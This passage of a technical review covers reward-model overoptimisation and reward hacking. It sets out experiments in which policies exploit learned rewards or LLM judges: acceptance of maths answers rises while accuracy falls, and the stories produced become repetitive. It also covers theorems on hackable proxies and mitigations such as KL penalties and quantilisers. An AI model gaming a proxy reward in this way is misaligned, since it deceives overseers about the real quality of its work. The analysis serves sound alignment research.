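These figures are stronger evidence against rapid growth than for the square root. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, R² was 57% for a curve proportional to *M* and 80% for one proportional to √M, but 99.0% for log M and 99.2% for √(log M). With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy very slightly better than √(log M). For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted clearly better. Under either formula, each tenfold increase in data adds at most about as much as the previous one.

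The experiments also stop at a KL divergence of about 8 nats and train no policies, so they can't show whether the same law holds at the much larger divergences that reinforcement learning reaches.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one. It was reasonable to hope that removing the reward model would also remove overoptimisation.

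Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. As they let the models move further from their starting point, the win rate rose and then fell. When they set loose limits on this movement, the models often performed best after a quarter of a single pass through the data.

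The 2022 reinforcement-learning curve fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in *d*, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning curve. The 1-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate almost immediately, and the largest model was less prone to deterioration. This need not conflict with the 2022 finding on policy size, because in DPO a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

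DPO still has a reward model in a mathematical sense. The policy implicitly assigns each output y a reward proportional to log(π(y) / π₀(y)), where π(y) and π₀(y) are the output's probabilities after and before training. Comparisons constrain these rewards only for outputs that appear in the data.

Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a prompt that has three possible outputs, A, B and C. The data contain two contradictory comparisons, one preferring A to B and the other preferring B to A. The training objective is then fully met whenever A and B are equally probable. A policy that produces each of them half the time meets it, but so does one that always produces C, which appears in neither comparison. In their small simulation, all three methods shifted probability onto sequences outside the data. Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible outputs, which leaves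 a great many others that could gain probability in this way.

### What a gold reward model leaves out

A safe distance measured with a gold model is only the distance at which that model's scores start to fall, which may differ from the point at which a human reader would see quality fall. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, best-of-n chose "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 30,000 draws, it chose an answer that described a pothole as a structural vulnerability. The gold model scored that answer at 0.55, so it counts as an improvement on the correct answer in the experiment.

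Raychev and colleagues found that their gold model missed a comparable flaw in stories. In one run, 94% of the policy's stories opened with the same line when its gold rating peaked. The gold model compares two stories for the same prompt, so it can't detect repetition across prompts, which anyone would notice after reading a handful of the stories. A different, much larger language model preferred the stories optimised against verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, too few to confirm their advantage under the gold model.

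Gao and colleagues think the main thing their experiment leaves out is the gap between labels and human intent. People sometimes choose responses that only look good. A policy could exploit this even if the proxy predicted people's choices perfectly, so real quality may peak earlier than the gold score.

Simulated judges can also be too consistent. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to stand in for human annotators. It agreed with people 65% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other, but training on its choices did not reproduce the overoptimisation seen with human feedback. Dubois and colleagues reproduced it by using 13 different simulated annotators and reversing a quarter of the choices at random. The gold labels in the 2022 experiment had no such noise, which is another reason not to treat its distances as safe limits for systems trained on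 human choices.

Human judges also see quality rise and then fall as optimisation increases. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI researchers optimised policies to different degrees against an early reward model and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

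Another way to check the result without a gold model is to use an answer key. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school mathematics problems, using judges that saw the policies' solutions but not the correct answers. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the acceptance rate for the smaller policy's answers rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a 1-billion-parameter judge from another model family, acceptance reached almost 100% and only 2% of the answers were correct.

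Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy never rose by more than four percentage points, and Wang could not distinguish gains that small from chance. When he rewarded the larger policy for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by about five points on a bigger test. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even then, so the judges may not be the reason it failed to improve. For the larger policy, Wang found no amount of optimisation against these judges that detectably improved accuracy.

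## Do the impossibility theorems rule out a good enough reward model?

An experiment shows that a particular reward model failed, and a better one might have lasted longer, whereas an impossibility theorem covers every reward model that meets its assumptions. The theorems on optimising imperfect rewards give good reason to doubt that a fixed reward model could stay reliable under unlimited optimisation. They don't rule out a reward model that developers optimise against only moderately or keep repairing.

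### Unhackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward *hackable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward, and *unhackable* otherwise. With a hackable proxy, a change of policy that raises the proxy reward can lower the true reward. Two kinds of proxy are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. A *trivial* proxy gives every policy the same value, and an *equivalent* one ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

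Their main theorem is that no other unhackable proxies exist if the set of policies contains an open set, meaning some policy and every policy whose probabilities differ from it by a small enough amount. The set of all stochastic policies, which choose their outputs with some probability, meets this condition. The set of policies that come close to the maximum reward also meets it, so the theorem still applies if we ignore bad policies.

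An example shows how strict the definition is. Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, A, B and C. Their true rewards are 3, 2 and 0, and their proxy rewards are 3, 1 and 0.

| Policy | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 3 | 3 |
| Always B | 2 | 1 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 |
| A or C with equal probability | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The proxy ranks all three outputs correctly. But it is hackable because it scores the half-and-half mixture above B, while the true reward scores B above the mixture.

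The proof uses the same kind of mixture, a policy that produces A with probability λ and C otherwise. Always producing B has the same true value as the mixture with λ = 2/3, but the same proxy value as the mixture with λ = 1/3. Every mixture between those two has a higher proxy value than B and a lower true value. To avoid misranking any mixture against B, the proxy would have to give B a reward of exactly 2. At 1.99, it would still misrank a narrow range of mixtures.

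Yet optimising the original proxy would probably do no harm. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it would make the same choices as with the true reward. A more gradual method multiplies each output's probability by exp(k × proxy reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the three outputs start out equally likely, the average true reward rises from 1.67 at k = 0 to 2.76 at k = 1 and 2.97 at k = 2. The average can't fall as k increases, because its rate of change equals the covariance between true and proxy reward under the current policy, and two rewards that rank outputs in the same order can't have a negative covariance. This proxy is therefore hackable, but it stays reliable however far either method optimises it.

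Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it "clearly too restrictive". One reason is that it takes into account good policies with low proxy reward, which optimisation is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also stress that a hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking.

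With only finitely many policies, however, every true reward has a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to it, provided the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition to correct the original theorem. Visit counts record how often a policy is expected to take each action in each situation. With one prompt, they are just the probabilities of the outputs. For example, if the only policies are always A, always B and always C, a proxy with rewards of 3, 1 and 1 is unhackable because it treats B and C as equal but never reverses a ranking.

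The extra condition matters because a reward can rank policies on a line only in one order, in the reverse order, or as all equal. The theorem offers little practical help with language models. Stored weights have limited precision, so the number of possible policies is technically finite, but enormous. The proof also constructs a suitable proxy by altering the true reward until the first tie appears, which a developer can't do without knowing the true reward.

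A more useful way to relax the definition is to ignore small disagreements. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for errors in a model of how the environment behaves, counting a reversal only if both gaps exceed a chosen tolerance. If the same rule were applied to rewards, a tolerance of 0.5 would make the example proxy acceptable, because no pair of policies produces a reversal in which both gaps exceed 0.5. It then matters how large the disagreements are, and the remaining theorems are more informative about that.

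### Leaving out something people value

Reward models often miss part of what people want. In one example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot just decides which rooms to clean, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. An omission can therefore be harmless, depending on what the proxy might lead the robot to give up.

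*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves when leaving something people value out of a proxy must eventually make them worse off. In its model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but limited resources prevent all of them from increasing together. The proxy includes only some of these attributes, and an optimiser keeps raising the proxy's value towards its maximum.

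If the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because any resources still spent on it could be used to raise the proxy instead. That level may be tolerable. The stronger theorem adds two conditions. Moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Optimisation then pushes people's welfare below any given level, whatever incomplete proxy the designer chose. The first condition can hold when each attribute brings diminishing benefits or takes more and more resources to increase.

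One of their examples is a recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement quality each start at 1, and diversity and well-being each start at 7, for a total of 16. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, and the system raises these two equally while lowering the other two equally. True value rises to 20 when all four reach 5. If the system continues until diversity and well-being are zero, revenue and engagement quality each reach 7.07, and true value falls to 14.1 even though the proxy has risen throughout.

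This reproduces the rise and fall seen in experiments, but doesn't require noise or rare overrated outputs. The same could happen in fiction if a scorer rewarded vivid description but didn't measure pace, and more description slowed the story down. The theorem wouldn't apply if description and pace improved together. A story's quality also has a limited range, so the theorem's claim of unlimited loss fits systems that write text less well than systems that act on the world.

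Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found two ways to avoid the loss. The first is for the optimiser to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that gains in a suitably designed proxy are real gains. The second is for the designer to keep updating the proxy so that it always includes the attributes whose improvement brings the most value for the resources used. In the example, these are revenue and engagement quality until all four attributes reach 5, when the designer should stop. The second method works only if the optimiser wastes no resources and moves slowly enough for the designer to respond.

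A proxy that includes every attribute could still fail by giving them the wrong weights. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give the example of an AI system that runs a restaurant and whose objective includes both customer satisfaction and the number of meals served. Some proxies increase with both, but reach their maximum when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is at its lowest.

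The theorem applies whenever the range of possible outcomes is bounded. At worst, optimising such a proxy leads to the least valuable outcome in which no attribute could improve without another getting worse. If people would accept every such compromise, wrong weights do limited damage. A rubric with a complete list of criteria is therefore safer when its criteria conflict less.

### Low average error

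Developers train a reward model to have a low average error on their data. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, relate this error to *regret*, the true reward lost by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one. They prove that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions for which a reward model with an error that low can still lead to high regret.

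The case of a single prompt shows how both can be true. Let D(y) be the probability of output *y* in the data, and e(y) the size of the reward model's error on it. The average error is

ε = Σ D(y) × e(y).

Choosing the output that the reward model scores highest instead of the best one loses at most the sum of the model's errors on those two outputs. If the model's average error on the data is ε and every output has a probability of at least D_min in the data, that sum is at most ε / D_min. An average error of 0.001 therefore limits the loss to 0.1 if the rarest output makes up 1% of the data. If the rarest output occurs once in a million, the limit is 1,000, which is too high to be useful.

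No dataset could give every possible story a reasonable probability, because even two choices for each of 550 words would allow about 10¹⁶⁵ stories. In the earlier example, one output in 1,000 had a quality of −3 and a score of 10. This adds only 0.013 to the average error, but it would ruin best-of-1,000.

Cross and colleagues prove a similar result for a proxy that rarely differs from human values by more than a small tolerance. However small the tolerance and however rare the larger errors, some proxy meets this standard but gives its highest score to the worst possible state. They construct this proxy by making a close copy of human values and adding a very narrow spike where their value is lowest. A powerful enough optimiser will find the spike, even though random checks will almost certainly miss it.

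They also give a discrete example with two railway switches, which allow four arrangements, one of which causes a crash. A proxy that is right about the other three but gives the crash the highest value is wrong about 25% of the arrangements. Twenty switches would allow about a million arrangements, and one wrong value among them could be just as disastrous.

Cross and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce such a proxy. The spike in the proof is artificial, and they expect the most natural proxies to be much better when errors are rare. They suggest that training may favour simple functions, which could make an isolated spike unlikely. Estimating that probability would require knowing much more about which functions training tends to find. The theorem therefore limits what a low error rate can guarantee, but doesn't show how often reward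 models with low error rates fail.

Small errors can also matter more when rewards accumulate over many steps. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching a goal earns a large reward, followed by a long period with none. An intermediate state helps the agent reach the goal but should earn nothing itself. If the proxy gives that state a twentieth of the goal's reward, the policy with the highest average proxy reward stays there and never goes on to the goal.

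### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent about human preferences. The designer supplies a proxy reward once, such as a reward model fitted to a fixed set of human choices. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The rewards are *consequentialist*, meaning that they depend only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about.

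They define performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold *v*, chosen between two levels of expected true reward. The *contemporary value* is the best that a policy can achieve with no information about the environment or human preferences. A robot controlled by a random neural network would probably fall over and do little harm. The *primordial value* is the best that can be achieved when a capable agent maximises a reward function that carries no such information. That agent might competently rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose, which would usually be much worse.

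The theorem gives the minimum information, in bits, that the proxy must carry about the true reward if the agent is to reach the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))].

Here *q* is a baseline equal to the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward under this arbitrary optimisation. The expression in brackets is the KL divergence, in bits, between two coins that land heads with probabilities *v* and *q*. It grows as acceptable outcomes become harder to find by chance.

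The other factor depends on *attainability*. An agent that understands its environment could act to make a given outcome as likely as possible. The outcome's attainability is that maximum probability, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The highest attainability of any outcome is called *p*.

To see why *p* matters, suppose that outcomes fall into a million random groups, and the agent will discover that only one group is possible. The designer doesn't know which, so the proxy must rank an acceptable outcome first in every group. This takes separate information for each group, which adds up to a million times as much as for one group.

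With *v* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.01, the part in brackets is

0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505) = 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits.

If attainability is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.33 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes. A binary human choice carries at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, about 53 times as many as the LitBench scorer had for training. If random noise reversed a quarter of the choices, each would carry at most 0.19 bits, and the proxy would need about 12 million comparisons. Collecting that many would be a large task, but not an impossible one. A reward model built on a pretrained language model can also use information about human preferences from its training text.

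Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger quantities: one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes to specify, and a sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem gives totals this large only if the baseline term is much smaller.

| Baseline term (q) | Bits in brackets | Total information at p = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.3 | 0.3 megabytes |
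| 10⁻⁶ | 9.0 | 1.1 megabytes |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 165 | 21 megabytes |
| 2 to the power of −16 trillion | 8 trillion | 1 million terabytes |

Because of the logarithm, even a baseline of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ gives a manageable total. The last row requires the chance that pursuing an arbitrary goal leaves anything of value to be too small to write out as an ordinary decimal. This might be reasonable if an outcome is a complete record of everything that happens and almost every possible record is worthless, but people don't judge the future by comparing complete records one at a time.

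### What happens if outcomes resemble one another

Like the square-root law for comparison data, the theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, learning that one outcome is terrible provides no information about another that differs only in one irrelevant detail.

A second theorem from Marklund and colleagues allows some generalisation. It assumes that the designer and agent know how to sort outcomes into groups, that all outcomes in a group have the same reward, and that rewards are independent between groups. The formula stays the same, except that *p* becomes the highest attainability of any group. The agent can reach a group by producing any of its members.

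They argue that this is unlikely to help much. If similar outcomes are either all possible or all impossible, then in a deterministic environment a group is no easier to reach than one of its members. But the result depends heavily on this assumption. If instead a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the chance that at least one is possible is 63%, and the minimum falls from 2.33 million bits to 3.7 bits. Real outcomes presumably lie between these two cases, but the theorem doesn't establish where, and it doesn't cover groups whose rewards are related.

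The bound can be much lower for writing. If the outcome is the text produced for one known prompt, a language model can produce any text, so attainability is 1 and, with the same threshold and baseline, the minimum is only 2.33 bits. The minimum becomes large again if the system must handle a million equally likely prompts and a good answer to one reveals nothing about the others. But many preferences about stories hold across prompts, so assuming that independence greatly overstates the difficulty. Advice that changes what someone does is closer to the original setting, because its effects depend on circumstances the designer can't list beforehand.

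### Gains from limited optimisation

Marklund and colleagues also prove a positive result, which they call Goldilocks' law. The agent's starting distribution is a random choice among the policies that are best without any information. The agent then tries to increase the proxy reward, but is penalised according to its KL divergence from this distribution. A parameter λ sets the optimisation pressure, and at λ = 0 the agent keeps the starting distribution.

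The theorem requires only a positive chance that some starting policies are better than others in the actual environment. Then, for any positive limit on information, there is a proxy within that limit and some positive λ for which expected true reward exceeds its current value. So a proxy with even a fraction of a bit of information can help if the agent doesn't optimise too hard.

The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple η of the true reward plus independent noise. As optimisation begins, true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true and proxy reward, as in the three-output example. The noise contributes nothing on average, so the rate is η times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. This rate is positive, so a small enough amount of optimisation increases true value.

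The same calculation suggests why an imperfect reward model can be useful early in training. Quality will rise at first under this kind of optimisation if the starting policy's better outputs tend to get higher scores. The theorem doesn't show how large the gain will be or how to find the best λ, and it doesn't guarantee that a given reward model's scores will have a positive covariance with quality.

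### Who calls the problem fundamental

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the problems with this form of training into tractable and fundamental ones. Better methods could solve the tractable problems within this form of training, but the fundamental ones require approaches from outside it. They classify reward hacking under an imperfect proxy as fundamental, and the tendency of reward models to generalise badly even from correct labels as tractable. On this view, developers can make a reward model much better without making it safe to optimise indefinitely.

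Skalse and colleagues similarly conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deployment. They also acknowledge that, as of 2022, developers could usually avoid reward hacking with some care. Their warning is stronger than the theorem justifies because it relies on the strict definition.

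Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) are more optimistic in their research plan, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They assume that a system can learn what users want accurately enough to be useful. They also show that, in principle, for any desired behaviour there is a reward function that makes it optimal. This result doesn't contradict the theorem about unhackable proxies, because making the right behaviour optimal is much easier than ranking every policy correctly. But it doesn't show that developers can learn such a reward function from human choices.

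*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives a practical reason for optimism. Its method trains a policy on a flawed, human-written reward. People then compare that policy's behaviour with a reference policy's, and a learned correction lowers the reward for steps the original overrated. The process then repeats. In simulated control tasks designed to produce reward hacking, this method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. A few corrections may be enough when the original errors are concentrated in a few places. This is weaker evidence about stories, where the flaws may be harder to locate.

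Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually correct any particular failure once they have found it, but worry that a very capable agent has too many possible failures for anyone to rule out in advance. They suggest continuing to learn about human preferences while the agent acts, an approach their theorem doesn't cover. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people will notice and correct failures faster than optimisation produces new ones, and whether the early failures will be mild enough to learn from.

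### Which standard each theorem affects

The theorem about unhackable proxies doesn't rule out reliability without limit, because it concerns a stricter standard, as the three-output example shows. The omitted-attribute theorem does rule it out wherever that theorem's conditions hold. The results on average error show that good performance on a test set can't establish reliability without limit. The information bound shows that achieving it can require a lot of information when an agent faces many unforeseeable situations, though the amount could be anything from a few bits to more than anyone could supply.

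None of these theorems rules out a reward model that is reliable within an optimisation budget, and Goldilocks' law directly supports that possibility. But Fluri and colleagues show that a reward model with low error can still lead to a policy with high regret, even when training penalises distance from the starting policy. How much optimisation is safe also depends on how common extreme errors are.

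The negative results all concern a fixed proxy, so they don't rule out a reward model that stays reliable through repeated updates. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeatedly changing the proxy can keep true value rising, and can reach the best possible state if the attributes omitted from each proxy are also held constant. However, they assume that the designer knows at every stage which attributes matter most, and developers who rely on a reward model usually don't know this.

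## Can limiting the optimisation keep the reward model reliable?

Developers who can't remove a reward model's errors can still limit how far a policy goes in exploiting them. The usual method is to penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point π₀. In the standard form, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, training looks for the policy π that maximises

average of r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

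where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for this objective reweights outputs as in the earlier three-output example, multiplying each one's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(r(y)/β). At β = 1, an output that scores 3 points more than another becomes about 20 times as probable relative to it as it was at the start. At β = 0.5, the factor is about 400.

*Early stopping* is simpler. The developer saves the policy at intervals during training and keeps the version from just before quality began to fall.

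### Does the penalty do more than early stopping?

Gao and colleagues trained policies with penalties of different strengths. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off sooner, but the score at any given KL divergence was about the same as without a penalty. The proxy score at that divergence was higher, so the gap between the two scores widened. The researchers concluded that the penalty acted like early stopping, but cautioned that this result could be "particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", the settings that developers choose before training.

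Later experiments have given mixed results on how much the penalty helps. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave scores without reasoning first. The policy exploited the judge in much the same way at all four penalty strengths they tried and with no penalty.

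In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found a clear benefit. They tuned the penalty for each policy size and stopped every run early. The table shows how often a GPT model preferred the policy's answers to reference answers.

| Policy size (parameters) | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
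|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

The runs without a penalty also used early stopping, so here the KL penalty had an effect that early stopping alone did not. The results may differ because Gao and colleagues used an algorithm that already limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version. They noticed that this limit seemed to reduce overoptimisation more than an explicit penalty did, but could not explain why.

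The gradient penalty in the last column instead favours policies whose average score would barely change if their parameters changed slightly. Ackermann and colleagues reason that similar outputs usually have similar quality, so a score that differs sharply between them is probably wrong. The penalty should make it harder for a policy to settle on a narrow spike like the one in Cross and colleagues' proof. It may not help if the reward model overrates a broad class of outputs, such as long answers, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it could even favour such errors.

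A KL penalty of any strength measures how much the policy has changed, which is a poor guide to how much harm the change does. Suppose that 1% of a policy's stories originally contained the word "galactic". If the policy changed to write only those stories, in the same relative proportions as before, its KL divergence from the original would be only log 100, or about 4.6 nats. Harmless changes of style could produce a much larger divergence. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge", because it limits the damage that a flawed reward can do without correcting the flaw.

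### When extreme errors are too common

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that the penalty's usefulness depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. They write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds *t* eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *t*, and *light-tailed* otherwise, as with a normal distribution.

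Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality do little harm. The best policy multiplies an output's probability by exp(score/β), which equals exp(quality/β) × exp(error/β). If quality and error are independent, the second factor doesn't affect average quality, so quality improves as if the reward model made no errors. If quality is normally distributed, its average rises by its variance divided by β, so lowering β to weaken the penalty keeps improving the policy. The argument holds for any independent error whose tails are light enough that the average of exp(error/β) is finite at every β.

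With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality. For example, suppose that the chance of an error above *t* is 1/t² for every *t* above 1. An error above 10,000 then occurs once in 100 million outputs. Now raise the total probability of those outputs to 0.001 and scale down the rest to make room. This adds at least 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 to the average score. The KL divergence is

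0.001 × log(0.001 / 0.00000001) + 0.999 × log(0.999) ≈ 0.0115 − 0.0010 = 0.0105 nats.

If error is independent of quality, these outputs are no better than average, so quality doesn't change. The policy could get the same increase with even less KL divergence, only about 0.00015 nats, by giving a probability of 0.00001 to errors above a million. If error were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, raising its average by 10 would take at least 50 nats.

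The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that the KL divergence would more often grow with the reward, in which case quality might improve too. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed value. Once the average score is high, a policy can raise it further without increasing the KL divergence by making its rare exploits more extreme, and may give up quality to do so.

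To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, the researchers examined one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly normal, but its scores for random strings were harder to classify. The researchers then searched for strings that Starling would greatly overrate. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. This is good evidence that the trick in the example would not have worked on Starling. It is weaker evidence about errors in general, because the search could cover only a tiny fraction of possible strings and the tests measured total scores, not errors.

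If errors in real reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails can't explain the overoptimisation that experiments find. Kwa and colleagues think it happens because errors depend on quality. In their example, quality has a standard normal distribution, and the reward model scores outputs exactly right if their quality is above 1 or below −1. For the mediocre outputs in between, it adds normal noise with a variance of 4, so its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Outputs that score above 1 have an average quality of about 0.74, but those that score above 4 average only about 0.32, because nearly all of them are mediocre outputs that happened to get large positive noise. At still higher scores the average slowly rises again, but it never passes 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0.) A reward model that is erratic only about ordinary stories could therefore mislead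 a policy without making any extreme errors.

Limiting the range of scores rules out the heavy-tailed case. If every score lies between 0 and 10, giving an extra 0.001 of probability to the highest-scoring outputs adds at most 0.01 to the average. A judge that grades from 0 to 9 already has such a limit, as does a rubric with a fixed maximum. But in the earlier best-of-n example, a score of only 10 was enough for the rare flawed output to ruin the result. A limit can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues point out that capping a stock-trading agent's rewards would give it no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

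### Finding where quality turns

A developer can stop at the first lasting decline in quality if quality rises to a single peak and then only falls, but has to keep looking if it might recover later. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives a theorem about when there is only one turning point.

The theorem describes outputs by their rank *u*, the fraction of the original policy's outputs that score lower. Under best-of-n, as in the derivation of its KL formula, this rank has a density of n·uⁿ⁻¹, which shifts steadily towards 1 as *n* grows. Suppose, as a made-up case, that the average quality at rank *u* is u − u⁹⁹. Quality then rises with the score until about the 95th percentile and collapses to zero at the very top. The average of uᵏ under best-of-n is n/(n + k), so the expected quality is

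n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 99).

This is 0.49 for a single draw, peaks at 0.82 when *n* is 10, and is back to 0.49 when *n* is 100.

According to the theorem, expected quality has at most one turning point if raising the optimisation moves probability up the ranking in a regular way. Best-of-n does this, and so does the ideal KL-penalised policy as β falls. Quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The published version places almost no restriction on how quality varies with rank, and in that form it is false. Suppose that outputs have quality 1 between the 70th and 80th percentiles and in the top 0.1%, and quality 0 everywhere else. The expected quality of best-of-n is

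0.8ⁿ − 0.7ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which rises from 0.10 at *n* = 1 to 0.17 at *n* = 4, falls to 0.03 at *n* = 25, and reaches 0.63 at *n* = 1,000. The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if average quality changes direction at most once as rank increases. That is plausible for a reward model that is broadly right except near the top of its ranking.

Khalaf and colleagues use the result to choose *n* without trying every value. Their method, HedgeTune, takes a sample of outputs with both proxy scores and true-quality scores. It estimates the true quality at each proxy-score rank, then calculates the *n* at which the expected quality of best-of-n stops rising. They tested it with small reward models trained on a gold model's choices, using 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. HedgeTune found the peak in quality when overoptimisation occurred. The best choice was not to optimise at all when a proxy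 disagreed with the gold model throughout.

The theorem is less useful for reinforcement learning, because a real training run updates a neural network from samples and isn't guaranteed to move probability up the ranking in the way the theorem requires. A fall in quality during training could therefore be temporary.

### Limiting how much more likely any output becomes

Another cautious approach is to limit how much more likely any output can become. Jessica Taylor proposed this in *Quantilizers* (2016). *New paper* (2015), an announcement from her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates the problem with the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and does so regardless of whether it causes a crash. A *quantiliser* ranks the starting policy's outputs by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. With *q* = 1%, no output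 becomes more than 100 times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most 100 times what the starting policy would cause. As the forum post *When to use quantilization* explains, Taylor also proved that quantilising yields the highest proxy reward for any given cap on how many times more likely an output can become.

In the earlier example, the flawed outputs (one in 1,000, with a quality of −3) all fall in the top 1% and make up a tenth of it. The other nine tenths have an average quality of about 1.9, so the quantiliser's average is about 1.4. Best-of-100 has the same cap of 100 but averages slightly less, at 1.3. Always choosing the top-scoring output would give −3.

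The guarantee is proven, but it is useful only if 100 times the starting policy's expected harm would be tolerable. The quantiliser also can't do anything the starting policy would almost never do, which rules out much of what developers want from training.

A softer approach is to penalise large increases in probability more heavily than KL divergence does. The *χ² divergence* (chi-squared) is the average of (π(y)/π₀(y))² over the starting policy's outputs, minus 1. In the heavy-tailed example, moving 0.001 of the probability to outputs with errors above 10,000 adds only 0.01 nats of KL divergence, but the χ² divergence is about 100. It is still about 100 when the exploit is rarer and its errors are above a million, so making the exploit rarer and more extreme no longer reduces the penalty.

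Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan used this divergence in *Correlated Proxies*. They assume that the proxy has a known correlation with true quality on the starting policy's outputs, and count it as reward hacking if training makes the policy worse than it was at the start. Their method subtracts a multiple of the square root of the χ² divergence, which gives a lower limit on the change in quality. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prepare for the worst case directly. They train the policy against whichever reward function would be worst for it among all those with the assumed correlation ρ. If *g* is the gain in proxy reward, and both rewards are measured in standard deviations, they prove that

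gain in quality ≥ ρ·g − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − g²).

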